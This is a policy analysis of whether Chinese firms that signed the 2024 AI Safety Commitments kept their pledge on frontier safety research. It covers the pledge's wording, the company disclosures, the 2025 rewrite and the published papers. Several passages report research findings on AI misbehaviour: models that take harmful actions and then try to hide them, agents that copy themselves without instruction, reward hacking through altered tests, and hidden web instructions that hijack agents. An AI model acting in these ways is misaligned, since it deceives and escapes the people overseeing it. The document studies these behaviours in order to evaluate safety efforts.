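# Did the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 AI Safety Commitments keep their pledge on frontier safety research?

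## What the companies promised in December 2024

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) are six voluntary pledges that 17 Chinese companies signed on 24 December 2024. The signatories include most of the country's leading developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In the sixth pledge, all 17 companies promised to advance research on "frontier safety and security" and to share the findings with the public.

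Frontier safety research examines the risks of the most capable AI systems and of their newest uses. It covers software agents that carry out tasks on their own, people who use a model to do serious harm, and systems that escape human control. Whether the companies kept their promise depends a good deal on how one reads item six, because it is only four sentences long in English and most of its terms are vague.

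### The alliance and the ministry behind it

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is an industry body with strong ties to the Chinese state. According to Luong and Arnold's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (2021), a group of institutions founded it in October 2017 to help carry out that year's national AI plan, under the lead of four state bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Companies made up 511 of the 567 members that Luong and Arnold could identify, but state-owned enterprises and government bodies held nearly half the seats in the top membership tier. Luong and Arnold thought it reasonable to assume that the alliance follows the central government's priorities where these differ from the industry's. A former MIIT vice minister now chairs AIIA's strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence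 Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026).

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, researched and drafted the commitments and issued them through AIIA, according to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on the governance of AI safety. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018) describes CAICT as the ministry's arm for overseeing important industry alliances and as a participant in official cybersecurity reviews. CAICT also runs AIIA's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is AIIA's secretary-general. CAICT mentioned both roles when it announced the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a rewritten version of the pledges from CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions.

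The 2024 Commitments are not law. In the preamble, the companies speak of "industry self-regulation" and accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text gives no specific body the power to check on them and sets no penalty for failing to comply. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI noted the lack of binding enforcement but took CAICT's early requests for progress reports as a sign of serious intent.

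Signatories have another reason to take the pledges seriously, because an AIIA pledge may later become the basis for regulation. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, pointed out that AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that this work became a foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The prospect of regulation gives companies an incentive to comply but doesn't oblige them to, and the evidence for it here is a single precedent.

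### Who signed

The English list gives the companies' registered names, some of which are hard to recognise. "DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax, and "Zero One Everything" is 01.AI. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine. Under their familiar names the 17 are:

- the large technology groups Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group;
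- the language-model start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- the older AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and 4Paradigm;
- the cybersecurity company 360;
- the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the latter through its AI subsidiary.

By January 2026 CAICT counted 22 signatories.

DeepSeek trains models that compete with the best in the world, while Megvii became known for image recognition and China Mobile runs a telephone network. All the signatories made the same commitment on frontier research, regardless of their size or how close they were to the frontier.

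Some obvious candidates were missing from the first list of 17 signatories. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024, describes a Beijing conference that June at which the chief executives of Baichuan, Moonshot AI, ModelBest and Zhipu, all start-ups, discussed AI safety. Baichuan's chief executive compared advanced AI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot AI's raised the possibility of a model with intentions of its own. Of the four companies, only Zhipu signed in December.

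### Item six, clause by clause

In items one to five, the companies promised to set up safety teams and risk management, test models before release, protect their data, secure their infrastructure, and tell the public about a model's capabilities, limitations and risks. These five items cover how a company runs its own products, and only item six is about research.

In the clause's heading, the companies commit to "vigorously advance" the research. Their first duty is to assess risks in "cutting-edge application domains", such as agents based on large models and embodied intelligence, meaning robots and other machines run by AI. The risks listed are "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements". "Frontier" here describes the application, not the power of the model, so a study of a modest model inside a warehouse robot would qualify. Bias also counts equally with loss of control,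 so a company could comply with the letter of the clause by publishing a careful study of discrimination by a hiring agent, without ever studying whether agents resist shutdown.

The second duty is to share research findings "with the public transparently". This is the most testable part of item six, because outsiders can check whether a paper is public. The clause does not specify a form, so a journal article, a technical report or a blog post would count. It has no exception for trade secrets or dangerous details. Read strictly, it covers unflattering results as well as good ones, though outsiders cannot know what a company found but did not publish.

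The last duty is to develop and deploy AI that embodies "the principle of AI for good" and helps with society's most pressing problems. This is hardly a promise to do research, let alone safety research. Almost any useful product in medicine or education would satisfy it, and if such products counted as frontier safety research, no signatory could break the pledge. Whether a company kept its research promise therefore depends on the duties to assess and to publish.

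### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese title of the 2024 Commitments is 人工智能安全承诺, where 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI researchers usually use "safety" for preventing harm that a system may do by accident, through misuse or because it pursues the wrong goal, and "security" for protecting the system and its data against attackers.

In its 2026 report, CAICT labels item six 前沿安全研究, "frontier *anquan* research". *Anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". The same word appears in the list's labels for the pledges on data (数据安全) and infrastructure (基础设施安全), where an English reader would expect "security". Official English translations vary. Concordia AI observed that the English version of a major Communist Party resolution of July 2024 used AI "safety" where earlier documents had used "security". In the title of the 2025 rewrite, CnAISDA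 translated the word as "security and safety". In item six, the English sentence about agents and robots refers to "security risks" and then lists bias, discrimination and uncontrollable behaviour, all of which an English-speaking researcher would call safety problems.

This widens what counts as compliance. A paper on how to stop hackers from hijacking an agent fits item six just as well as a paper on agents that deceive their users. Counting both is legitimate, since the Chinese word covers both and the two problems overlap in practice (a hijacked agent is also out of its owner's control). But a company with a large cybersecurity department could meet the pledge with work it already does, and a long list of security papers would be weak evidence of its interest in catastrophic risk.

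### What item six leaves out

Item six sets no budget, deadline or number of papers or projects. It does not define "frontier" or list catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It also does not mention international exchange; the closest the document comes is a line in the preamble about earning "the trust of the global community". Looking ahead to 2025, Concordia AI called the timelines for carrying out the domestic pledges "undefined".

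The missing list of catastrophic risks is the most telling of these gaps, because the drafters knew the subject. CAICT had discussed loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse in a safety report in September 2024, and did so again in reports that December, the month of the signing. China's cybersecurity standards committee had also covered similar risks in its September framework. The omission looks deliberate, although nobody involved has explained it publicly.

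The absence of a funding figure is less surprising, since voluntary pledges seldom include one. But AIIA has backed a goal with money before. Luong and Arnold describe a 2018 medical AI competition whose winner received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund.

### The Seoul model

Seven months before the Chinese signing, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), usually called the Seoul Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. MLex (2025) reported that 01.AI joined in February 2025, and Concordia AI soon afterwards counted three Chinese signatories.

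In the Seoul text, the companies also undertake to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by frontier AI models and systems", and immediately afterwards they promise to use frontier AI on "the world's greatest challenges". Item six likewise follows a promise of research with a promise to do good.

| | Item six | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Assess risks in frontier applications, such as agents and robots | Prioritise research on societal risks of frontier AI |
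| Publication of findings | Promised, in general terms | Not part of the research clause |
| Meaning of "frontier" | Undefined | General-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models |
| Money | None | No sum, but a promise to "continually invest" in risk assessment and mitigation |
| Deadline | None | None for research; a published safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 |

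On research alone, the Chinese promise is no weaker than its foreign counterpart, and on publication it is stronger. The main difference is the purpose of the research. Under the Seoul Commitments, a company must set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and in the extreme refrain from developing or deploying a model whose risks it cannot bring below them. It needs research to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Item six doesn't tie research to any such decision, so its text would allow a signatory to publish an alarming result about its own agents and still release them.

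Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, analysed the two documents in January 2025 and concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese text directly. His evidence was that both cover red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), transparency and internal safety structures, sometimes in identical wording. He also observed that China often launches a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one, as when it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023.

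According to Singer, the Chinese text covers data and infrastructure security more fully than the Seoul text and includes a line on open-source models, which several of the signatories release. It lacks the core of the Seoul text, which is the red lines and the steps to take when a model crosses them. He suggested that the Chinese government wanted AI to boost the economy and that red lines could have looked too restrictive so soon after its crackdown on technology companies.

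The evidence for borrowing is good, but it rests on resemblance, and no statement from the drafters confirms it. Item one does include a threshold of a sort, since the companies promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines". But each company sets its own baselines, "realistic" is open to interpretation, and the pledge specifies no consequence if a model falls short.

### Four questions for the evidence

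With a promise this loose, a signatory can offer almost anything as proof that it complied. Four questions help to sort the evidence.

1. **Did a signatory do the work?** Much Chinese safety research comes from universities and state laboratories, which did not sign. A paper with one author from Tencent and nine from a university is weaker evidence than one from Tencent's own team.

2. **Does it concern frontier risks?** The letter of item six admits bias in a robot and break-ins to an agent. Work on loss of control or on misuse for serious harm lies closer to what most people understand by frontier safety, and deserves a separate count.

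3. **Was it published?** Internal tests may be excellent, but the companies promised findings that the public can read. A statement that a company has a research programme is not a finding.

4. **Is it new, or larger than before the signing?** Chinese institutions were already publishing about 18 frontier safety papers a month in 2024, up from about seven in 2023, by Concordia AI's count, and the number of private company labs with a steady record in the field had grown from two in May to five by the end of the year. Some of what came out after the signing was already under way. In January 2025, for instance, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy released a paper on using debate between strong models to help a weaker model supervise them. It appeared within weeks of the signing, too soon for the pledge to have prompted it.

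## How the companies reported, and how the pledge was rewritten in 2025

CAICT asked the signatories to report on their progress by 15 March 2025, less than twelve weeks after the signing. According to Concordia AI, CAICT wanted to know how each company had organised its safety team and what datasets it used for safety evaluations, so that it could compile best practices for the industry. CAICT also encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In those documents, the two American developers describe dangerous capabilities that would oblige them to add safeguards or hold a model back. CAICT was pointing the companies towards something stricter than the text they had signed.

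Safety teams and evaluation datasets fall under the first two pledges. As Concordia AI describes the request, no part of it concerned research under item six, but a company with a good method for testing agents could have submitted that method as research.

### What 18 companies disclosed

The results appeared in July 2025 on a website that CAICT and AIIA had launched. In its January 2026 report, CAICT counted 18 companies and 43 "typical practices" across the six pledges. Its examples were safety team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response, which all fall under pledges one, two and four. Frontier research was one of the six headings, but CAICT gave no example of a project or finding that a company had disclosed under it.

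Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, described the 43 entries as brief summaries of common practices. Concordia AI found them "relatively generic" and learned little from them about individual companies. If the entries were split equally among the pledges, about seven covered item six, though a short list proves little by itself. Brief summaries can point to research, but they can hardly be the published findings the companies promised.

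CAICT did describe the work of several signatories elsewhere in its report, without saying whether it took the examples from the disclosures:

- Tencent's Zhuque Lab built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for vulnerabilities.
- iFlytek audits the code of its model-training platform and attacks its own systems to find weaknesses.
- Ant Group worked with Tsinghua University and Nanyang Technological University on a method for finding harmful entries in a language model's vocabulary.

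Only the Ant Group project is research in the usual sense, and none of the three deals with loss of control. When CAICT discussed testing models for deception, it described methods from Anthropic, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, OpenAI and other foreign organisations, but none from a signatory. It may have chosen these methods because they are the best known. But it had the companies' own reports, and a strong Chinese example would have suited a report about Chinese industry.

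### The five newcomers and the missing four

The website also showed five new signatories, which Concordia AI named as Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. Honor and Vivo make phones, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin sell cybersecurity, and ZTE makes telecommunications equipment. Together with the original 17 they account for all 22 signatories in CAICT's January 2026 count, so the list apparently did not grow in the second half of 2025. (The older figure survives in places: China Daily, in its coverage of the International AI Safety Report 2026, still mentioned 17.)

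None of the companies added to the list is among China's leading developers of language models, and Moonshot AI, Baichuan and ModelBest were still not on it.

If all 18 companies that disclosed were signatories, four signatories did not disclose. CAICT's report does not name the companies in either group, but at most five of the 18 were newcomers, so at least 13 of the original 17 disclosed something. That is a respectable response to a voluntary request, though companies had to do little if a generic summary was enough.

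### Whether anyone checked

CAICT drafted the pledge and also collected and published the reports on it. Its January 2026 report mentions no audit of the disclosures by CAICT or anyone else. CAICT treats verification as future work and suggests that the industry could use tests, sandboxes and cooperation with third parties to make sure that what companies disclose is true and works in practice. It also observed that testers in China and abroad had not yet agreed on what to measure or how.

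In the report's preface, CAICT thanks four signatories, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, for their guidance and support. That is normal for an industry project, but it means that the report is not an outsider's view, and CAICT's praise for the disclosures adds little to what the companies say themselves.

In November 2025 CAICT published test results for 15 open-source coding models from three signatories, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarised the results. CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". With plain-language requests, non-experts could obtain working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. Against advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

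CAICT's willingness to publish such unflattering numbers about members of its own scheme counts in its favour as a tester. But it tested how models behave, which cannot show whether a company has the safety team it described or does the research it claims.

Outsiders can check promises of this kind using what companies make public. Wang, Huang and colleagues did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023. CAICT's report has no such scores. To score companies on item six, an outsider would need named companies and specific findings, which generic summaries don't provide.

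### The 2025 rewrite

On 26 July 2025, at the same Shanghai conference, CAICT's president Yu Xiaohui presented a revised pledge, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, together with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, another government-affiliated think tank. It was issued in the name of CnAISDA, a network that its members had launched that February as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, confirmed at the event that the network had government support.

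The first five pledges stayed essentially the same. The drafters rewrote item six and added a seventh.

| | Item six in 2024 | Item six in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Advance frontier safety and security research | The same, plus preventing risks in "frontier fields" |
| Risks to assess | Bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" | Abuse of AI systems |
| Where the risks arise | Frontier applications, such as agents and embodied intelligence | "Frontier fields" and "high-risk scenarios", with no examples |
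| Publication | A separate sentence, directly after the duty to assess risks | Part of the sentence on AI for good |

Concordia AI judges that the new version focuses slightly more on frontier safety but still does not define the risks. The new text is an improvement because it covers misuse in dangerous settings instead of bias, and calls for preventing such misuse as well as assessing it. Yu warned at the same session that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. "High-risk scenarios" may well refer to such cases, although the drafters did not say so.

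One drawback of the rewrite is that it removed "uncontrollable elements", the only words in item six that pointed to loss of control. The change fits CAICT's priorities that November, when it ranked loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority. It judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.

The duty to publish also changed. In the China AI Industry Alliance's 2024 text, the promise to share findings comes straight after the duty to assess risks. In the text that CAICT published in 2025, it comes between a promise to develop AI for good and the aim of helping with society's challenges. The assessment of misuse comes afterwards, with no mention of publication. On a natural reading, companies now commit to publishing their research on beneficial AI but can keep their risk assessments private. One reason to allow this is that a detailed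 study of how to misuse a model can be dangerous, but the drafters could have made an exception for dangerous details instead of loosening the wording.

Item seven is new. It calls for active participation in "global dialogues on AI safety, security and governance" and for sharing experience and best practice in identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It also covers public education and skills training, to narrow the gap between people who can use AI and those who cannot. A company could therefore count a training course as work under item seven even if it had not discussed risk with any foreign developer.

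### Was DeepSeek missing from a second round?

Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that some key stakeholders, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If DeepSeek, China's best-known AI start-up, had signed in December and dropped out by July, that would be a bad sign for the whole scheme. The opposing account is that the Framework was a plan for follow-up work that companies had not yet had the chance to sign, and that DeepSeek disclosed its practices that same July.

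The documents contain little evidence of a second round of signatures. According to the Framework's preamble, members of CnAISDA launched the commitments. CAICT published the text without a list of companies. CnAISDA's eight founding members are universities, research institutes, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks. Alibaba and Tencent are absent from the Framework in the same way as DeepSeek, so the absence is not evidence about DeepSeek in particular.

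Concordia AI listed the five newcomers among the changes in the "updated" commitments, which suggests that companies had signed the new version. CAICT's later account suggests otherwise. It attributes the 22 signatures to the 2024 Commitments, describes disclosures under six headings rather than seven, and mentions no company signatures on the Framework. Even on Concordia AI's reading, DeepSeek is still a signatory, because the five newcomers joined the original 17, which included DeepSeek.

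The opposing account is only partly right. The Framework is a full set of pledges in the same form as the 2024 text, and its initiators adopt it as their "code of conduct", so it is inaccurate to call it a work plan. The plan is in the accompanying statement, where CAICT promised to work with the "signing companies" on disclosures and tests that would put the Framework into practice. CAICT evidently expected the existing signatories to follow the new text, but that expectation is weaker than a company's signature.

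It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek disclosed in July, because CAICT's report does not name the 18 companies that did. DeepSeek was probably among them, since they included at least 13 of the original 17. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records that Zhipu answered the institute's safety survey that July and DeepSeek did not. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not answer either, so the survey is poor evidence that DeepSeek is unusually secretive.

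As far as the documents show, the companies signed only the 2024 text, so the later rewrite does not release them from assessing the risks of agents and robots or from publishing what they find. A signatory that stayed away from international exchange did not break a promise, because item seven was not in the 2024 text.

### After January 2026

CAICT kept building its testing programme. It had already worked with more than 30 organisations to set up a safety benchmark for large models, and in 2025 it reorganised the benchmark into five areas, one of them for frontier risks. The newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that in 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for the year's first batch of AI safety assessments. Participation is presumably voluntary.

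There is no public record of a second round of disclosures. Concordia AI's headlines between May and October 2026 covered ByteDance's new safety department, the staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and a new version of the national AI safety governance framework, but no further disclosures or new signatories. A quiet update to CAICT's website would not appear in these headlines, but a round as large as the one in July 2025, which Concordia AI covered, would be more likely to. The 18 companies' summaries from July 2025 remain the only known collective report on the pledge.

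## What safety research the signatories published

Research papers, company announcements and the tallies that outsiders keep of both are better evidence of research than the July 2025 disclosures.

### Output before the pledge

Chinese research on frontier safety was growing fast before any company signed the commitments. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Chinese researchers published nearly 15 papers a month in the six months to May 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months.

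Concordia AI counted papers and preprints if Chinese authors had contributed substantially and the work studied frontier models, mainly large models and models for scientific research. It left out many safety papers on smaller models. It also excluded security topics such as protecting a model's data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but included attacks that make a model misbehave and the misuse of models for cyberattacks or weapons. This scope is narrower than that of item six, which covers both safety and security.

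Few of the authors worked for companies. Concordia AI identified 11 key research groups, most of them at universities. Each had at least one researcher who was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on three or more of the papers. ByteDance's Responsible AI team qualified with work on "unlearning", which removes harmful knowledge from a trained model, but the ByteDance researchers who did the safety work were based in the United States. Tencent's WeChat AI team was not among the 11, though it and Peking University had studied how to plant hidden backdoors in shopping agents and other agents that use tools.

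Concordia AI's later figure of about 18 papers a month covers the whole of 2024, so the increase from 15 to 18 is only approximate. These national counts also do not show how much the signatories contributed.

### Company papers in 2025

Concordia AI highlighted 21 Chinese technical papers from 2025 in three of its newsletters, and named a signatory as a contributor to three of the papers. Only one of those came from a company without a university partner. Universities and state-backed laboratories wrote most of the 21. The newsletters select notable work and leave out parts of the year, so they give only a rough idea of the companies' share, and the companies may well have published more.

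The only paper by a company alone is on debate, and Alibaba's DAMO Academy released it just after the signing. It addresses how people can supervise a system more capable than themselves, a central problem in the field. Researchers often study this by using a weak model to stand in for the human and a strong model for the future system. As Concordia AI describes the method, two strong models first debate a question, and the weak model learns from their arguments to become a better supervisor. The weak model then gives feedback while the strong model learns. The method helped most when a group of small models did the supervising.

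This paper is frontier safety research. Huang Fei, one of its authors, also co-wrote a 2023 preprint on whether Chinese models share human values, so Alibaba had some interest in the subject well before the pledge. It is unclear whether debate still helps when the strong models have learned to mislead their judge.

The other two papers appeared in September 2025, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) lists both:

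- **Safe-SAIL**, by Renmin University, Zhejiang University and Alibaba, uses sparse autoencoders to map the parts of a language model that bear on safety. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. In 2024 Concordia AI had found Chinese work on interpreting frontier models relatively scarce, so this paper adds to a thin field.
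- **SafeSearch**, by Tsinghua University, 01.AI and Nanyang Technological University, automates attacks on search agents, which are language models that look things up for the user. It matches the wording of item six closely, since agents are one of the two applications that the clause mentions.

Neither paper can be credited to the company alone, and a list of institutions does not reveal who did the work.

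DeepSeek and Huawei published safety results for models that month. DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* on its reasoning model R1 came with a safety evaluation. The company rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably better with an external system that screens risky conversations. The difference matters because anyone can download R1 and run it without that system. DeepSeek published an unflattering result, as item six requires on a strict reading, but most of the evaluation concerned harmful answers to users rather than loss of control.

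Huawei worked with Zhejiang University on DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 retrained to refuse more requests. Huawei reported that the model blocked nearly 100% of harmful requests made directly, but only about 40% of those disguised, for example as role play. Huawei deserves credit for publishing the second figure, which is more informative because people with bad intentions will try disguising their requests. Part of the training targeted politically sensitive content. Avoiding politics more reliably helps a model comply with Chinese content rules, but doesn't make it less likely to escape control or help with a weapon.

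Employees of two signatories, Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek, also helped write an article in *Science* on Chinese AI regulation. The article is about policy and is not technical research. According to Concordia AI's summary, it noted possible "extreme risks" from the misuse of open-source models and urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems.

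### Agents in 2026

OpenClaw, an agent program, spread quickly in China in early 2026, and government bodies warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick it into leaking data. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that Ant Group and Tsinghua University responded with a five-layer security framework covering the agent's whole life cycle. The work fits item six well, because it assesses the risks of a new application and publishes the findings. But public alarm about OpenClaw explains the work at least as well as a pledge signed more than a year earlier.

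In early February, 13 companies signed separate commitments on agent safety drafted by AIIA. These are further promises, so they do not count as research under the 2024 pledge.

DeepSeek's work on agents relates more closely to the problem of controlling AI. In October 2026 Concordia AI covered the company's methods for reducing reward hacking, which happens when a system finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. A coding agent might change the tests meant to check its program. Researchers worry that a capable system trained in this way will learn to satisfy whoever grades it and ignore what people want. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to solve the problem, because customers don't want an agent that fakes its results. The research is no less relevant to safety for that, but the commercial motive weakens any claim that the pledge prompted it.

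Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. A staged release lets a developer see how early users treat a model before everyone has it. This is a sensible precaution for a company that publishes its models' weights, since it cannot take them back. But the staged release was a product decision, so only what Zhipu published about the risks behind it would count towards item six.

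### An outside tally

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and counts the technical safety papers they published up to 31 May 2026. The institute counts a paper only if it could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from AI systems with the wrong goals. It excludes papers on capabilities or hallucinations, as well as model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model.

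| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhipu | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three Chinese signatories, only Alibaba published any qualifying papers. It published one in 2024 and three in the following 17 months, too small an increase to attribute to any cause. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also published none, so the lack of safety papers is not unique to China. Still, Alibaba published far fewer than the three leading American developers.

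The zeros may understate what the companies published. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracking project AI Lab Watch, compiled the original list, and the institute's staff added the Chinese companies later. They may have missed papers, especially those in Chinese or with a company's name far down the author list. The tally excluded model cards, which may be why DeepSeek's evaluation of R1 did not count, and Concordia AI covered the work on reward hacking after the tally had closed. DeepSeek's zero is better read as meaning that the company had published little or nothing specifically about extreme risks by May 2026. The index does not cover the other signatories, including Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Ant Group and MiniMax.

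Seven experts graded the companies on the evidence the institute collected. In the category "existential safety", which includes technical research and support for outside researchers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu all received an F. The scale is severe, since even Anthropic and OpenAI, with dozens of papers, received a D+. Overall, Zhipu and Alibaba received a D- and DeepSeek an F. The reviewers urged all three to move from "passive deference to regulation toward proactive safety research". They credited Zhipu with some proactive research built into its products, and Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendencies to misbehave.

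The institute also lists the three companies as signatories of the 2025 Framework, but CAICT reports company signatures only for the 2024 Commitments. If the institute is right, the rewritten item six also applies to them. None of the three has published its own safety framework.

### Staff, computing power and money

The most specific public evidence about resources comes from two reorganisations at ByteDance. In August 2026, TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) described a new top-level department at the same level as Seed, the company's AI research unit. Two months later, Seed set up its own team, Alignment & Preparedness.

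Seed wants to hire ten researchers for its AI safety team, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The team's agenda includes safety training, automated searches for vulnerabilities, tools to monitor and explain what a model does, test environments for agents and preparation for emerging risks. Seed also said it would seek independent testing and give the team computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models. That capacity would matter more than the ten hires, because experiments on large models need a great deal of computing power. Seed gave no figure for it, so outsiders cannot check whether the team receives it.

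Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) repeated a report in the Shanghai newspaper The Paper that no other frontier laboratory in China had such a department. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a department. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Alibaba and Zhipu some credit for dedicated safety teams, and ByteDance had a Responsible AI team by 2024. AsiaOne called the announcement a rare public disclosure by a major Chinese developer, which suggests that the others have said little about their own efforts.

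The team's research is still only planned, and it has no findings yet. ByteDance announced the team almost 22 months after the signing, when the safety of agents was under scrutiny in both China and the United States. In its recruitment notice, Seed gave a business reason for the research, presenting safety as a condition for deploying models on a large scale.

Even less information is available about funding. The Future of Life Institute looked for grant programmes for outside safety researchers and found none at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu. Meta and xAI had none either, but OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research in February 2026, and Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5–15 million a year. The three Chinese companies do help outside researchers by publishing their models' weights. DeepSeek also releases versions saved partway through training,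 which lets others study how a behaviour develops. American companies that keep their weights private offer most researchers nothing comparable, although publishing weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards.

### Research by institutions that did not sign

Much of the Chinese work on loss of control in 2025 came from outside the companies. A team with members from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute tested 12 leading models on 14,400 simulated decisions in settings such as war and pandemics. According to Concordia AI's summary, many models chose a harmful action without any malicious prompt and then tried to cover it up, and models that reasoned better were often more dangerous.

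The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution, tested whether agents copy themselves without being told to. The agents faced a surge in demand on their system in one scenario and cuts to their resources in the other. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. The phrase "uncontrollable elements" in item six seems to call for this kind of assessment, but the laboratory had not signed the commitments.

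The same laboratory has a framework for managing frontier risks that goes well beyond the pledge. It covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk, where a developer should suspend development or deployment. When the laboratory applied the framework to recent frontier models, none crossed a red line.

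Concordia AI helped to develop the framework, so it is not independent of the laboratory. It also discloses in its newsletter that its chief executive, Brian Tse, and its safety research manager, Duan Yawen, contributed to a paper on AI deception led by Peking University. These ties could make it more generous to Chinese academic research, or better informed about it. But neither institution signed the commitments, and Concordia AI's low opinion of the July 2025 disclosures suggests that it is willing to criticise the companies.

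### Whether the research reached the models

Third-party tests of a signatory's models can indicate whether research has affected its products, though they are not the signatory's own research. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform scores Chinese and foreign models on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* presented the platform's early results. Over the previous year, the highest risk score on record across the industry had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. By contrast, the scores of models from three signatories, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba (the Qwen family), rose sharply at first but then fell, at least for cyberattacks. The scores of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout.

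A company's score may fall because of good safety research, but the company can also lower it by copying published methods or adding a filter. The score may also not fall after the company publishes a useful paper, since the research may take years to affect a product.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The signatories' publications match this pattern, addressing refusals and agent security more often than whether a system stays under control. The match is only suggestive, because Concordia AI's finding applies to frontier models in general.

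In the August update, risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so some of the increase may come from changes in how it measures risk. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, CAICT reported that agents running on a user's own device seldom produced harmful content, but that many could not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks.

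## Whether the signatories took part in international exchange

The promise of international exchange dates only from the Framework of July 2025, so anything the companies did before then is background rather than evidence of compliance. Even after that date, item seven binds them loosely at best, but its call for global dialogue and the exchange of experience with risks is a useful standard for judging what they did.

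To exchange experience, a company has to show foreign counterparts how it tests its models, or do research with them. Attending a conference or signing a joint statement counts at most as taking part in dialogue.

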